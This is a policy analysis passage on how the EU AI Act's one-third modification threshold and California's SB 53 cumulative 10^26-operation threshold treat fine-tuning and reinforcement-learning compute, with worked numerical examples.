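According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to stay below that threshold. WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the figure as indicative. The underlying criterion is whether the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities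 or systemic risk, which is the potential for large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models.

The criterion applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model, however much compute it uses.

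The one-third threshold is far too high as a measure of changed capability. Fine-tuning all of a model's parameters takes about as much compute per token as pre-training, so a modifier would need about a third as many tokens as the original developer used to reach it. In experiments by Yu and colleagues, SFT on 16.8 billion tokens raised Qwen 3.5 35B's score on SWE-bench Verified from about 20% to 61%. A run of that length would reach the threshold only if the base model had trained on fewer than about 50 billion tokens, and developers now use trillions. Part of the improvement came from learning to work as an agent at all, but that still greatly changes what people can do with the model.

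Long RL runs can also stay below the one-third threshold. One third of the compute for Olmo 3 32B's main pre-training run is about 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The team's 21-day RL extension used about 113,000 GPU-hours. If each GPU averaged 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is probably high for RL, the total would be 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the threshold. Capability also does not rise in proportion to RL compute. For example, the longest ScaleRL run gained little in its second 50,000 GPU-hours.

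An earlier draft set a much lower threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines*. Training every parameter of a 32-billion-parameter model on 16.8 billion tokens takes 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the draft would just have covered it. For Olmo 3 32B, the same run is about 1% of the final threshold.

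The low threshold would have been burdensome to apply. Hundreds of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard derive from Llama 3 8B alone, and a rule that covered many such projects would require paperwork from people who had changed little. Under the final criterion, small companies can tell clearly before they start training whether they will take on duties, and in most cases the original provider still has its own. The criterion is a defensible way to decide who fills in the documentation, but it does not show that smaller modifications are safe.

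A modifier also has to know the original model's compute, which many developers don't publish. An annex to the European Commission's (2025) guidelines describes ways to estimate training compute from the hardware or the model's architecture. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the fallback threshold when no estimate is possible is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. Suppose a model without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. A company that knows this can use up to 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to modify it before becoming a provider, while one that can't estimate the original compute has a limit about 60 times lower.

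Someone who modifies an ordinary model and crosses the one-third threshold has to document only their own changes. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* adds that someone who crosses it with a systemic-risk model takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notifying the Commission. The threshold therefore matters most for the models where a low-compute modification could do the most harm.

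### California's cumulative count

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. Developers of such models must publish certain safety information, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have further duties, including publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

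Counting all training compute covers models that a threshold based on pre-training alone would miss. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and the same again for RL, the total of 1.8 × 10²⁶ is well above SB 53's threshold, although the pre-training compute alone is below it. This matters more as post-training takes a larger share of compute.

The sum gives operations in post-training and pre-training equal weight, which the evidence contradicts. If the same developer spent only 1% as much compute on RL as on pre-training, the total would be 9.1 × 10²⁵, below the threshold. But if that RL gave a compute-equivalent gain of 10, then on the tasks it improved, the model could match one pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁶ operations. GPT-5 is likely a real example of a better model with a smaller total, based on Epoch AI's comparison of it with GPT-4.5.

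The total also depends on what counts as RL compute. Suppose the developer uses 4 × 10²⁴ operations to update the model during RL and 1.2 × 10²⁵ to generate the responses it learns from. With the 9 × 10²⁵ for pre-training, the total is 9.4 × 10²⁵ if only the updates count and 1.06 × 10²⁶ if generation counts too. "Computing for reinforcement learning" most naturally includes both, and a developer near the threshold would need to keep records of both.

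Neither the Californian nor the European threshold counts the compute a model uses to answer questions. The verifier in Davidson's survey increased that compute 200-fold but added only 0.05% to training compute, so it would barely change the total counted under either rule.

A threshold of 10²⁶ operations is still a practical way to identify the few developers able to build the largest models, because a developer can estimate its operation count before training starts and can't lower it by choosing an easier test or testing carelessly. The count is much less suited to deciding when one of those models needs a new assessment. SB 53 has a separate provision for this that doesn't depend on compute, which requires a developer to publish a new transparency report before or when it deploys a substantially modified version of a frontier model. As with Anthropic's "significantly more capable" wording,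 the developer first judges whether a round of post-training has changed the model enough.
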